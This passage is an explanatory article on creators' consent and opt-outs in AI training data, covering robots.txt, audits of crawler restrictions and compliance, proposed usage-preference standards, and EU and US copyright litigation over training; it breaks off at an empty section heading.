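# Creators' consent and opt-outs in AI training data

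## How creative works become training data, and what consent would mean

Generative AI models, the systems behind chatbots and image generators, learn from training data, which consists of text, images, audio or video that people nearly always made for some other purpose. Developers took most of it from the public web, mostly without asking. Writers, illustrators, musicians and publishers have objected in public and in court, and several ways of refusing now exist. Website owners can post signals to ask AI companies' crawlers (programs that automatically visit and copy web pages) to stay away. European Union law gives copyright owners a right to opt their works out. Private organisations keep registries of refusals and certify models whose developers asked first. How much say these measures give creators depends on how their work gets into a model.

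### From a blog post to a model

Suppose an illustrator publishes a post on a blog-hosting service in March 2019. It has two ink drawings and 600 words about the foxes on her street. The page's code includes a short caption for each drawing, which software can read aloud to blind visitors.

Within weeks, a crawler from Common Crawl copies the post. Common Crawl is a non-profit that has stored hundreds of billions of web pages since 2008 and gives the archive away in monthly releases. Its copy of the post contains the text, the captions and the web addresses of the drawings, but usually not the image files.

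The illustrator's words and drawings end up in different datasets. The words go into C4, which Google researchers built from the April 2019 release of Common Crawl, using automatic rules to remove duplicates and low-quality pages. The remaining text came from 15.9 million web domains, according to *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024), an audit of the websites behind C4 and two similar datasets. The drawings are listed in LAION-5B, which a German non-profit released in 2022. Its makers extracted image addresses and captions from Common Crawl and kept the 5.85 billion pairs that an existing AI model scored as a good match. The dataset doesn't include the images themselves, so a developer who wants to train on it has to download the drawings again from the illustrator's blog.

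Next, in training, software splits the post's text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns them into numbers. The model predicts each next token, and the software slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to improve the prediction. *Copyright, AI, and the Future of Internet Search before the CJEU* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), by the legal scholar Philipp Hacker, explains that training raises a copyright question because it requires at least a temporary copy of the post. The EU's top court has held that copying as few as eleven words can fall under copyright if they show originality.

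A refusal could take effect at several points along this route:

- **Before the crawl.** A password, or a signal that the crawler obeys, keeps the post out of everything downstream.
- **In the archive.** Common Crawl can delete its copy, but not the copies that other people have already downloaded.
- **In the dataset.** Whoever assembles C4 or LAION-5B can leave out works on a list of refusals. With LAION-5B the illustrator can also take the drawings offline, and the address then leads nowhere for the next person who tries it.
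- **Just before training.** The developer can check its data against the same list one last time.

There is no comparable step after training. Training on the fox post changed a great many parameters by tiny amounts, and millions of other pages changed the same parameters, so an engineer cannot find and delete the part of the model that holds the post. Removing the post from the dataset affects only models trained later. The developer could retrain from scratch without it, at great expense, or add a filter that blocks outputs resembling the drawings, though a filter doesn't change what the model has learned. Researchers also work on "machine unlearning", adjusting a finished model until it behaves roughly as if it had never seen certain examples, but it is hard to show that this has worked. A work's influence can still be concrete, since models sometimes reproduce passages of their training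 text exactly.

A chatbot can also use the fox post without training on it. In retrieval, a user asks about urban foxes, the system fetches the page live, and the model writes an answer with the page's text in its input. The model's parameters do not change. Refusal works much better here than in training, because a site that blocks the next fetch can drop out of the next answer. The harm is also different, because the reader gets what the post had to offer and never visits the blog. Hacker discusses a Hungarian press publisher that sued Google after its Gemini chatbot summarised an article about a celebrity's plan to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. Readers often cannot tell whether such a summary came from training or a live fetch, but a creator may want to allow one and refuse the other. An illustrator who lives on commissions might welcome an answer that links to her blog and still want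 her drawings kept out of the next image generator.

### Whose refusal counts

So far the illustrator has owned everything except the server. If a magazine had commissioned the drawings under a contract that gave it the copyright, she would still be the creator, but the magazine would be the rightsholder, and the hosting company would still run the website. The three might want different things. The illustrator wants no AI company to use her work, while the magazine would happily sell its back catalogue for training. The hosting company blocks every AI crawler because the traffic costs money, or perhaps admits them all because it has sold access to its users' posts. Only the hosting company can change the site's crawler settings, and as a rule only the magazine can sue for infringement, so the illustrator can do neither.

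Creators don't agree with one another either. The Authors Guild, which campaigns for writers, sued OpenAI in September 2023. The Authors Alliance, a group for authors who want their work to circulate widely, has filed a brief on OpenAI's side in the same litigation (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*).

A licence is permission from the rightsholder, usually with conditions and often for a fee. A copyright exception lets people copy without a licence in circumstances the law lists. An opt-in rule bars use of a work until someone entitled to give permission does so, while an opt-out rule allows use until someone entitled to object does so. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive combines an exception with an opt-out.

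### How robots.txt works

The commonest way to refuse is a text file called robots.txt, which sits at the top level of a website and lists the pages that crawlers may visit. The convention dates from the mid-1990s. Website owners wanted to stop crawlers from overloading their servers, or from wandering for ever through the pages of an online calendar. Four lines are enough to bar an AI crawler and admit a search engine:

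```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
User-agent: Googlebot
Allow: /
```

GPTBot is the crawler OpenAI uses to collect training data, Googlebot is the crawler for Google Search, and the slash means the whole site. The last two lines are not strictly necessary, because a crawler may visit anything the file does not forbid.

That default undoes much of the refusal. The file above does not mention CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, so Common Crawl may copy the fox post, and OpenAI or anyone else may then train on the archive without GPTBot visiting the blog. An owner who wants to stay out of all AI training has to know the name of every relevant crawler, including new ones as companies launch them. The owner could instead disallow all crawlers except those on a list, but this might exclude useful services the owner has never heard of.

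The format also lets site owners set rules for particular crawlers, but not for particular uses of the pages they collect. It has no rule for allowing indexing but forbidding training, or for allowing university research but forbidding commercial products. For its own models, Google has defined a name, Google-Extended, which site owners can disallow to ask Google not to train Gemini on their pages. The name doesn't belong to a separate crawler, and Googlebot fetches the pages anyway, so the opt-out works only because Google chooses to honour it. Longpre and colleagues point out that a website's terms of service can ban a use outright, but that most crawlers ignore such terms.

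A robots.txt file also covers only the site it is on, so it doesn't protect copies of a work posted elsewhere. If an admirer reposts an illustrator's fox drawing on a forum, the forum's file governs that copy, whatever the file on her blog says. If her blog is on a hosted platform, she probably cannot edit its file anyway. Robots.txt restrictions have still multiplied since mid-2023 because nothing better is available.

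### What consent would require

Medicine has the most developed account of consent. In *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, a standard text since 1979, the philosophers Tom Beauchamp and James Childress break informed consent into elements. The patient must be competent to decide. The doctor must disclose what the treatment involves, and the patient must understand it. The choice must be voluntary, meaning free of coercion and manipulation, and the patient must decide and authorise the treatment. For research on human subjects, the World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki adds a right to withdraw at any time without reprisal.

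The fox post meets almost none of these conditions. Nobody disclosed anything to the illustrator, and she could hardly have understood the use in March 2019, before the image generators trained on LAION-5B existed. She made no decision about training, and withdrawing her work from a finished model is close to impossible. Even when people do get a choice, it may not be voluntary if refusing a company's AI products also means losing traffic from its search engine.

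The medical standard is arguably too high for AI training, since training on a drawing is not surgery. Copyright law has never required this much of a licence, which can bind an illustrator who signed it without reading it all, and the law has always let people quote and parody works without permission. These are fair objections to making the medical list a condition of lawful training. The list is still useful for measuring how much consent a scheme delivers, especially when the scheme promises "consent".

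Silence is the hardest case for that measure, because silence can be consent. In *Tacit Consent and Political Obligation* (1976), the philosopher A. John Simmons imagines a company chairman who announces a compulsory meeting and asks for objections. Nobody speaks. Simmons holds that everyone has thereby agreed, because they know the chairman is asking them something, have a definite time in which to answer, and can object easily and without serious consequences.

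The pages in C4 date from April 2019, but OpenAI and Google did not give website owners the names GPTBot and Google-Extended to block in robots.txt until 2023. Nobody had invited the illustrator to object in 2019. That invitation now exists, but a site without restrictions may belong to someone who approves of AI training, does not care, or has never heard of robots.txt. Longpre and colleagues counted the restrictions on thousands of sites and declined to say whether the earlier lack of them implied consent.

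Defenders of opt-out rules have a strong argument that asking every owner for permission is impractical. If writing to the owner of each image in LAION-5B took one minute, the job would take 97.5 million hours, or nearly 49,000 people working full time for a year. Many images share an owner, which would shorten the job, but finding an owner usually takes longer than a minute, and some owners are anonymous, dead or unaware that they own anything. One blog post adds too little value to a model to cover the cost of contacting its owner. A strict opt-in rule might therefore leave out most small authors, including willing ones, and favour developers rich enough to buy whole catalogues from large publishers. Search engines have run on an opt-out basis for decades, and few website owners want to leave.

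Rightsholders reply that asking permission is more practical than developers admit. The Copyright Alliance (2026), an American rightsholders' group, argues in a court brief that robust licensing markets for AI training already exist. This is more plausible for the magazine than for the blog, because one contract can cover a publisher's whole archive, while the illustrator has two drawings and no agent. Hacker, in Verfassungsblog, describes a split default, with opt-in for general-purpose or entertainment AI and opt-out for especially valuable uses such as medicine. He himself prefers a royalty or levy, which would pay creators without asking their permission.

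Practicality, even where the argument succeeds, is a reason for using works without consent. It does not turn the illustrator's silence into a yes.

### The position in the United States

American copyright law sets neither default for training. Courts ask whether the copying is fair use, weighing its purpose (including whether it is "transformative"), the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the work's market. If it is fair use, the developer needs no permission and an objection has no force in copyright. Otherwise, the developer needs a licence. Courts have so far ruled both ways. In June 2025, a California federal judge held in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training a language model was fair use but building a library of pirated books was not, and the case then settled, according to the law professor Jorge Contreras (2026). Another judge ruled for Meta the same week, finding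 that its use of thirteen authors' books was highly transformative and that the record held no evidence of market harm, according to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026). On September 29, 2026, a federal appeals court ruled against a start-up that had trained a legal search engine on summaries from Westlaw, the service it meant to compete with. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) held in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* that the start-up could not claim fair use. Its search engine only retrieved passages from court opinions and wrote nothing new, so the ruling does not settle whether training a chatbot is fair use. In October, a judge hearing music publishers' claims against Anthropic first appeared receptive to the fair use defence, in Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*, and nine days later called the company's arguments "slippery",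 in Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. The largest case, which combines about a dozen suits against OpenAI, was still pending in November, when the judge accepted 56 briefs from outsiders. The federal government has taken OpenAI's side, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*.

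## The "Consent in Crisis" study and whether crawlers obey

*Consent in Crisis*, a 2024 audit by the volunteer researchers of the Data Provenance Initiative, is the fullest record of how website owners reacted to AI crawlers. It found that refusals multiplied within a year. But the audit's headline numbers are easy to misread, and its warnings about the future of training data hold only if AI companies obey the refusals.

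### What the audit counted

Longpre and colleagues began with three public text datasets, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, which all include text from Common Crawl. They took the 2,000 web domains that supplied the most tokens to each dataset, about 3,950 distinct domains in total. They then added 10,000 domains chosen at random from the ten million that appear in all three datasets. For these 14,000 domains, they used the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of old web pages, to gather monthly copies of robots.txt and the terms of service from January 2016 to April 2024.

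The audit's percentages measure how much of each dataset robots.txt files would ban if someone collected the same sites again, since a new ban doesn't remove anything from an existing dataset. That share rose from about 1% of tokens in mid-2023 to between 5% and 7% by April 2024, after OpenAI and Google had published names that site owners could block.

Sites that bar a crawler supplied about 5% of all tokens in C4, but 28% of the tokens from its largest and best-maintained sites. The overall share is lower because the restrictions cover less of the text from the other sites. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 tokens, 100 from large sites and 900 from small ones. If the sites that bar a crawler include large sites with 28 tokens in total and small sites with 22, the restrictions cover 28% of the large sites' text but only 5% of the whole dataset (50 of 1,000 tokens).

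The study counted a site as "restricted" if its robots.txt barred the crawler of at least one of these organisations from every page: Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere, Meta, Common Crawl and the Internet Archive. The 28% was therefore not off limits to the whole industry. Among C4's largest domains, sites holding 25.9% of the tokens barred OpenAI, compared with 13.3% for Anthropic, 9.8% for Google's AI crawler and 4.1% for Meta. Meta could have obeyed every complete ban and still collected about 96% of that text. Longpre and colleagues suspect that many site administrators didn't know the names of the less prominent crawlers or couldn't keep their files up to date. The phrase "fully restricted from use" in their abstract overstates their findings, although the count also leaves out sites that barred a crawler from only some pages.

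The audit's third headline figure, that terms of service restrict 45% of C4, is looser still. Longpre and colleagues describe it in one place as text under crawling restrictions and in another as text under some form of restriction on data use. Their detailed estimate is 43.2%, give or take 15 percentage points, and terms that mention generative AI spread only in 2024. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, used a stricter definition, searching the terms pages of websites in five EU countries for explicit refusals of AI training or of text and data mining, the EU's legal term for automated analysis of digital content. Between 0.005% and 0.092% of sites had one. Lawenda counted sites, while Longpre and colleagues counted tokens, which gives more weight to large publishers with lawyers. Even so, most of the 45% probably isn't a refusal of AI specifically.

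A site's robots.txt often didn't match its terms of service. Longpre and colleagues reported that 35.1% of tokens in C4's largest domains came from sites with anti-crawling terms but no robots.txt file, and 20.3% came from sites with a restrictive robots.txt but no terms. (The first figure is hard to reconcile with their finding that almost none of these sites lacked a robots.txt file by 2024.) Some mismatches come from the limits of the robots.txt format.

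Other owners used the wrong name. On 4.5% of websites, robots.txt barred "anthropic-ai" or "Claude-Web" but not ClaudeBot, the name that Anthropic documents. Anthropic said that the other two were not its crawlers. A 2025 study of crawler restrictions also got the names wrong, still listing Claude-Web as the agent that fetches pages for Anthropic's users.

Some site owners blocked all crawlers instead of naming individual ones. Others blocked Common Crawl or the Internet Archive to stop AI companies from getting copies of their sites there. Sites that blocked another organisation on the list also blocked the Internet Archive in 32.3% of cases. This hurts historians and academic researchers, and more than 10,000 research articles reportedly cite Common Crawl. An illustrator who blocks crawlers to keep her drawings out of an image generator may also keep her blog out of the historical record.

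### What happened after April 2024

Longpre and colleagues used a standard statistical forecasting model to extend their trend lines by a year. They predicted that by April 2025, complete robots.txt bans would cover another 2 to 4 percentage points of the three datasets and another 7 to 11 points of the text from the largest sites. They expected restrictive terms of service to gain 6 to 10 points.

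Nobody seems to have repeated the audit on the same datasets, so these forecasts can't be checked directly. The nearest check uses FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web text that also comes from Common Crawl. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) removed every document that robots.txt closed to at least one AI crawler on their list as of January 2025, and lost 8% of the tokens. The audit's forecast implies a loss of 7% to 11% for April 2025. The two are consistent, but this is only weak confirmation because the datasets and lists of crawlers differ.

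Later surveys have mostly counted websites instead of tokens. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, fetched robots.txt files from the million most-visited sites in September 2025. They found that 10.6% of the sites banned GPTBot completely, as did 25.2% of the top thousand. Across the full million, 8.9% banned Google-Extended, so the gap between OpenAI and Google may have narrowed since the audit.

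Among news outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check rates highly for factual reporting, 55.4% barred GPTBot, compared with 3.7% of those with low ratings. Crawlers that obey these bans would therefore collect proportionally more news from low-rated outlets. Publishers don't always bar crawlers on principle. The *Wall Street Journal*, the *Washington Post* and *Le Monde* admitted OpenAI's crawlers and barred others, which Bouchaud and Ramaciotti attribute to licensing deals.

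Opt-outs are much less common among ordinary websites. In October 2026 Lawenda crawled 3.4 million sites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany, using lists from Common Crawl. The share of sites with opt-outs ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. These figures are probably too low, because sites that block Common Crawl's crawler tend to drop off such lists. In a random sample from Slovakia's official domain registry, 4.30% of sites had opt-outs, compared with 2.94% of the Slovak sites on the Common Crawl list.

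Lawenda also asked who had written the refusals. Shoptet, an online-shop platform, preselects an opt-out from AI training for its customers, and its template produced 78% of the Czech opt-outs and 70% of the Slovak ones. Without that template, the Czech opt-out rate would fall to 0.84%. Across the platforms in the study, default opt-outs covered 60% to 95% of a platform's sites, while those that owners had to switch on covered at most 2.1%. Lawenda calls this "delegated consent". It makes a rising count of opt-outs hard to interpret, because a refusal that a shopkeeper has never seen is as poor a guide to the shopkeeper's wishes as a missing robots.txt file.

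### Which crawlers obey

In the most detailed test of compliance, *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) logged visits to 36 websites at their institution, Duke University, over 40 days. On one busy site they also ran four versions of robots.txt for two weeks each. The first allowed almost everything, the second asked crawlers to wait 30 seconds between pages, the third confined most of them to a single directory, and the fourth barred most of them from the whole site. Eight crawlers, mainly from search engines, were exempt from the last two.

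Under the complete ban, a crawler could still fetch robots.txt. The crawler's score is the share of its requests that went to that file, so a score of 100% means it requested nothing else.

| Crawler | Company | Promises to obey? | Score, one directory allowed | Score, complete ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| GPTBot | OpenAI | Yes | 30.5% | 100% |
| ChatGPT-User | OpenAI | Yes | 13.1% | 100% |
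| Amazonbot | Amazon | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| PerplexityBot | Perplexity | No | 90.0% | 20.2% |
| Applebot | Apple | Yes | 44.4% | 4.3% |
| Bytespider | ByteDance | No | 0% | 2.8% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that crawlers comply less as the rules get stricter. Average scores fell from 61.8% for the 30-second wait to 26.1% for the complete ban, but the tests weren't equally hard. A crawler that requested one page and left passed the waiting test automatically, and many crawlers already waited at least 30 seconds between requests before the rule was introduced. GPTBot was an exception to the trend, ignoring much of the partial ban but obeying the complete one.

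The low scores are also uncertain, because the trial covered only one site and some visitors give a false name, so a company can be blamed for an impostor. Crawlers may also have acted on an old copy of robots.txt. Fewer than 40% of AI assistants and AI search crawlers checked the file again within a week, and the trial lasted only two weeks. Applebot's 4.3% looks especially doubtful. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024) found in a smaller test that Applebot obeyed robots.txt, as did GPTBot, ClaudeBot, Common Crawl's CCBot and three others. Bytespider failed both tests.

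There is good evidence that OpenAI's and Anthropic's declared training crawlers obey a complete ban. The evidence on retrieval is mixed. In the *Somesite* test, the assistants built into ChatGPT and Meta's products respected robots.txt, but 20 of 23 third-party crawlers never fetched the file. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a paid-access protocol, cites findings that Cloudflare published in August 2025, according to which Perplexity still collected pages from websites that had barred the crawler it openly names. Cloudflare relays and protects traffic for many websites and sells tools for blocking crawlers, so it has an interest in such findings. Retrieval is also growing fast, with crawling set off by users' requests increasing more than fifteenfold during 2025, according to *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a study of how online shops deal with AI agents.

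Even if crawlers obeyed every opt-out, Common Crawl's archive would still hold older copies of the pages. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti sampled pages in FineWeb-Edu from popular sites and found that over 20% of the tokens collected before 2024 came from domains that, by August 2025, barred Common Crawl from those pages. They also note that if a site bars GPTBot but not ChatGPT-User, its text can appear in users' chats, and a company that trains on those chats may train on the text.

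### What obeying would cost

Developers could go further and delete text from their datasets when its owner later opts out. To test how this affects a model, Fan and colleagues trained two models of 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, one from the full FineWeb-Edu and the other from the version without opted-out pages. Averaged over ten standard tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the full-data model scored 42.5% and the compliant one 42.8%. The compliant model's lead comes entirely from one test, Winogrande, and without it the full-data model leads by about 0.3 points. Both differences are negligible.

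They then removed 1,158 news publishers as well, whether or not the publishers had opted out, and the average barely changed (42.6%). Fan and colleagues think this is because other sites had republished the articles or reported the same facts. Some of the *New York Times*'s text did get through the filter because it also appeared on sites that hadn't opted out. The compliant model reproduced slightly less of the newspaper's text than the full-data model and scored slightly lower on a quiz about its articles (27.5% against 28.9%).

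The compliant model did worse, however, on facts from tables and lists and on spotting false claims written to mislead it. The largest loss was in medicine. When the researchers added opted-out medical pages back to a model's training data late in a much longer run, the model's score on a test of biomedical research questions rose from 61.4% to 63.0%.

It is uncertain how far this result carries over to commercial models, because the models tested were tiny by current standards. Both were also trained on the same number of tokens, so the experiment measured the effect of losing particular sources but not of having less text overall. A developer that already trains on all the good text it can find would face both effects. Still, the result undercuts the claim that developers must ignore opt-outs to build a capable model. It also weakens publishers' bargaining position, because a company has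 little reason to pay for news if leaving it out doesn't make its models worse.

### Attempts to replace robots.txt

Longpre and colleagues argued that website owners should be able to say how others may use their pages, instead of having to list who may fetch them. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group on this. Its latest draft, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), defines two uses: search and training generative AI models. An illustrator could write `train-ai=n, search=y` once, and it would apply to every company, including those that don't exist yet. If two statements about the same work conflict, the more restrictive one applies.

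The draft has no category for retrieval. It defines "search" as sending people to the original page, which excludes AI summaries, so the line above doesn't show whether the illustrator accepts them. The group had tried to cover AI output but couldn't agree. By November 2025 it was "back to square one", according to the IETF's *Session Summary* (2025), an AI-generated account of a meeting. In March 2026 its chair said it had removed many contentious terms, according to IETF minutes (2026). The group's target for a proposed standard was August 2026, but the August 19 draft still carries a notice that it does not reflect consensus. Even a finished standard would not bind anyone, since Keller and Thomson state that whoever receives a preference "has a choice whether to follow" it.

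Cloudflare has moved faster, partly because it can block crawlers without needing agreement, whether or not they read robots.txt. In July 2025 it began blocking AI training crawlers by default on new domains, according to *Content Independence Day, one year on* (Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear). (Lawenda describes Cloudflare as asking new customers, which would be closer to consent.) Since September 15, 2026, new domains have by default blocked training crawlers and AI agents acting for users, but only on pages that display ads (Cloudflare, 2026). Search crawlers are still allowed. Free accounts moved to the same settings unless they opted out, according to Engadget's *Cloudflare will filter out web crawlers that serve AI companies*. The default protects advertising income more than authorship, since an illustrator whose blog has no ads has to turn on the blocking herself.

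Some crawlers collect pages for both search and training. Cloudflare's settings against training block these crawlers too, according to its *Block AI Bots*. *terms.txt* reports that they make more than a third of the crawler requests Cloudflare has classified. A small site that refuses training may therefore disappear from search results.

Cloudflare introduced Content Signals in 2025. These are lines in robots.txt that work much like the IETF's vocabulary, with a third category, `ai-input`, for retrieval. They account for most Czech and Slovak refusals because Shoptet's default opt-out uses them. Search Engine Land's *Cloudflare offers way to block AI Overviews* reported that it was unclear at the launch whether Google would comply.

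Really Simple Licensing lets a site's robots.txt point to a licence, which can require credit, a subscription, a fee per crawl or a fee each time a model uses the page in an answer. A collective offers to negotiate for its members and share out the royalties, as music societies do for songwriters. That could suit an illustrator with two drawings and no agent, though her share would probably be very small. When the scheme launched in September 2025, its backers included Reddit, Yahoo and other web companies and publishers, but no major AI developer had agreed to pay under it. Cloudflare introduced its own payment system, Pay Per Crawl, in 2025 and relaunched it as Pay Per Use in July 2026.

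If such schemes succeed, more websites could charge fees that OpenAI or Google can afford but a university or start-up can't. Cloudflare itself has warned that locking content away harms the open exchange of ideas and disadvantages new AI developers. Payment also goes to whoever controls the website, who may owe the creator nothing. But leaving things as they are could also make the web less open. Longpre and colleagues expect that creators with no effective way to refuse will put their work behind logins and paywalls, or stop publishing online.

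## The European Union's legal right to opt out

Article 4 of the European Union's 2019 Directive on Copyright in the Digital Single Market lets rightsholders take away a developer's legal permission to copy their work, and a line in robots.txt can be enough to do so. Elsewhere, that line is a request, and a developer that ignores it may lose nothing but goodwill. Seven years after the directive, national courts disagree about what counts as a valid opt-out, and the EU's top court has not yet ruled on whether Article 4 covers AI training at all.

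### Articles 3 and 4

Copying a protected work in the EU normally requires the rightsholder's permission. Article 4 makes an exception for text and data mining (TDM), and anyone may use it, including for-profit companies.

The developer must have lawful access to the work. This covers pages that anyone can open, but not copies obtained by breaking a digital lock. Suno, an American company whose software generates songs, took recordings from YouTube by bypassing a measure that hides where the audio files are stored, according to the judgment of a Munich regional court (LG München I, 2026). The court found that Suno had no lawful access to the songs, a journalists' union branch reported in The Freelance (*German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright*, 2026).

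The copying must also be for the purpose of TDM, and the developer may keep the copies only as long as that purpose requires. Finally, the exception does not apply if the rightsholder has expressly reserved the use "in an appropriate manner". For works on the open web, a reservation must be machine-readable to be appropriate. The directive's preamble gives metadata and a website's terms and conditions as examples. The second example has since caused much of the trouble, because terms and conditions are usually written by lawyers for human readers.

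Member states had until June 2021 to put the directive into national law, so the illustrator could not have reserved her rights when Common Crawl copied her fox post in March 2019. She can do so now if she still owns the copyright. No one is required to tell her about this option, or to pay her if she doesn't use it.

Creators cannot opt out under Article 3, which lets research organisations, museums, libraries and archives copy works for scientific research. A contract cannot override this exception. One concern is that a non-profit could collect data under Article 3 and a company could then train on it. The LAION-5B dataset raises this concern, but a company that trains on it has to download each image again, and each new copy needs its own legal basis. For a commercial developer, that basis would be Article 4, which allows opt-outs.

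### Kneschke v LAION

The leading case on opt-outs concerns a photograph by Robert Kneschke. In the second half of 2021 LAION, the German non-profit behind LAION-5B, downloaded a preview of the photograph from a stock agency's website, used software to compare it with its caption, and kept the image's web address and description. The agency's terms barred access by "automated programs, applets, bots or the like", according to a notice from Germany's Federal Court of Justice, reprinted in CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026). Kneschke asked the courts for an injunction.

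He has lost twice, for partly different reasons. In September 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court held that LAION was doing scientific research, so Article 3 protected it and the agency's terms made no difference. The judges added that Article 4 would probably not have helped LAION. The agency's ban was in ordinary German or English prose, but the judges thought it might well count as machine-readable because large language models can understand it.

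The Hamburg Higher Regional Court dismissed the appeal in December 2025, taking the opposite view of the ban and holding that both exceptions protected LAION. In its view, a reservation is machine-readable only if software can interpret it and then skip the work without human help. Open Future's *LAION Round 2* (2025) summarizes this as a requirement that the reservation be "actionable" as well as readable. The judges applied the test to the technology of late 2021, before language models that could do this were widely available, and Kneschke had not shown that any software of the time could have acted on the agency's terms. The wording also counted against him. It banned bots, indexing, scraping and caching but never mentioned text and data mining, so software would have had to infer that the ban covered it, as Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V. (Higher Regional Court Hamburg)*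 explains.

The test is sensible in principle, because a crawler that visits billions of pages cannot have a lawyer review each one. LAION argued that software must be able to find, understand and classify a restriction without risk of error. The agency's terms illustrate how difficult that is, because read literally they would also have barred search engines, which a company selling pictures presumably wanted to allow.

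But the Hamburg test depends on the date of the copying. If the illustrator had written "no text and data mining, please" under each drawing in 2021, she would have reserved nothing against a crawler that came then, though the same sentence might bind one that came today. Open Future doubts that the court would have decided the same way about a download in 2025. A company that sells a language model for reading contracts would have trouble arguing that no software can understand a website's terms. The ruling therefore gives the weakest protection to the people who objected earliest, and it is a poor guide to whether an opt-out written in prose works now.

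Courts elsewhere have disagreed in similar ways. In late 2024 the Amsterdam District Court held in *DPG Media v HowardsHome* that Article 4 requires no particular technical standard, but that automated systems must in practice be able to detect and process the reservation. In October 2025 Denmark's Maritime and Commercial Court accepted a scraping ban in a website's published data policy as a valid reservation, which comes close to treating anything on a public web page as machine-readable. Neither dispute was about AI training, and neither court can bind the other, so for now the same written terms could be a valid opt-out in Copenhagen but not in Amsterdam.

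Kneschke appealed again, and the Federal Court of Justice heard the case on 3 September 2026. The presiding judge, Thomas Koch, confirmed that the download was legally a copy, which leaves open whether an exception justified it. Kneschke's lawyer said that comparing one picture with one caption isn't data mining, because mining means working through large amounts of data. LAION's lawyer called it a model example of data mining, according to the AFP report in Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training*. Koch also said that his court must refer any open question of EU law to the Court of Justice in Luxembourg. A week later, Preiss's *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform* (2026) reported that the court was "poised" to refer questions on text and data mining, machine-readable opt-outs and the research exception. The court left its decision date open at the hearing, but Zeitgeistish's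 *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) has since reported it as 17 December. If the court refers the case, a final answer is probably more than a year away.

### Whether Article 4 covers training

LAION copied Kneschke's photograph to check a caption, so even a final ruling may do little to settle whether the exception covers training. Critics of the exception argue that legislators in 2019 were thinking of researchers who search thousands of papers for a pattern, and that training a model that can write a song is a different activity. If they are right, no exception applies and developers need a licence for every protected work, so creators would have to opt in rather than opt out.

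The best-known ruling on the question is widely misdescribed. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. Its lawyers had switched off web search and asked ChatGPT simple questions such as "What are the lyrics of [song title]?", and it produced the lyrics with some changes. In November 2025 the Munich court ruled largely in GEMA's favour. The published judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), has a headnote, added by its editors, according to which the TDM exception covers assembling the training data but not training the model.

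The judges' reasoning is narrower. They held that the exception applies in principle to training language models. It covers the copies a developer makes while preparing the data, and the model may absorb information such as grammar, common terms and how words relate. But OpenAI's models had memorised these lyrics so thoroughly that a simple request was enough to reproduce them. The judges treated the memorised lyrics as further copies inside the model, which fell outside the exception because they served no analytical purpose. They compared the model to an MP3 file, which is still a copy of a song even though compression removes some of the sound.

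In a later passage that could have much wider effects, the judges wrote that the exception does not cover training on protected works if developers cannot prevent memorisation with the technology available. They also noted that researchers have no complete way of stopping models from reproducing their training text. Together, the two statements could again require licences for training nearly every large model. OpenAI has appealed, and higher courts may well hesitate to go that far based on nine famous songs, whose lyrics appear on hundreds of websites and are therefore much easier to memorise than text that appears on only one.

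On 3 November 2026, Maciej Szpunar, an advocate general at the Court of Justice, advised the judges not to answer the questions about training in *Like Company v Google*, a Hungarian case. The judges are free to disagree with him. He considered the questions hypothetical because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles, and because the publisher was relying on a special right over the *online use* of press articles, which he does not think includes training. He answered the questions anyway for completeness. According to the summary in the CJEU's *Comunicado de prensa n.º 155/26* (2026), he concluded that developers may generally train language models on protected works under the TDM exception.

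That is the most senior view so far, but it is not a ruling. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, warned that some of his views on hypothetical matters were provisional and that he might refine them in later cases. The European Copyright Society, a group of academics, had already urged the court to be cautious because the facts of the case were unclear. Still, Szpunar and the Munich judges both accept that Article 4 generally applies to training. If the Court of Justice does too, the remaining argument will be about works that a model has memorised.

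Szpunar's advice on retrieval also matters for opt-outs. Google had argued that a publisher who leaves an article freely accessible implicitly licenses chatbots to use it. Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, reports that Szpunar rejected this argument, partly because Google uses the same bots for its search engine and its chatbot, so a publisher who blocks them may suffer in search results. Yet a few paragraphs later he described publishers as being in a strong bargaining position because chatbots need their news. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, rightly finds these two points hard to reconcile, since a chatbot that loses one publisher can use another's articles, while a publisher that drops out of Google loses most of its readers.

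### From a right to a duty

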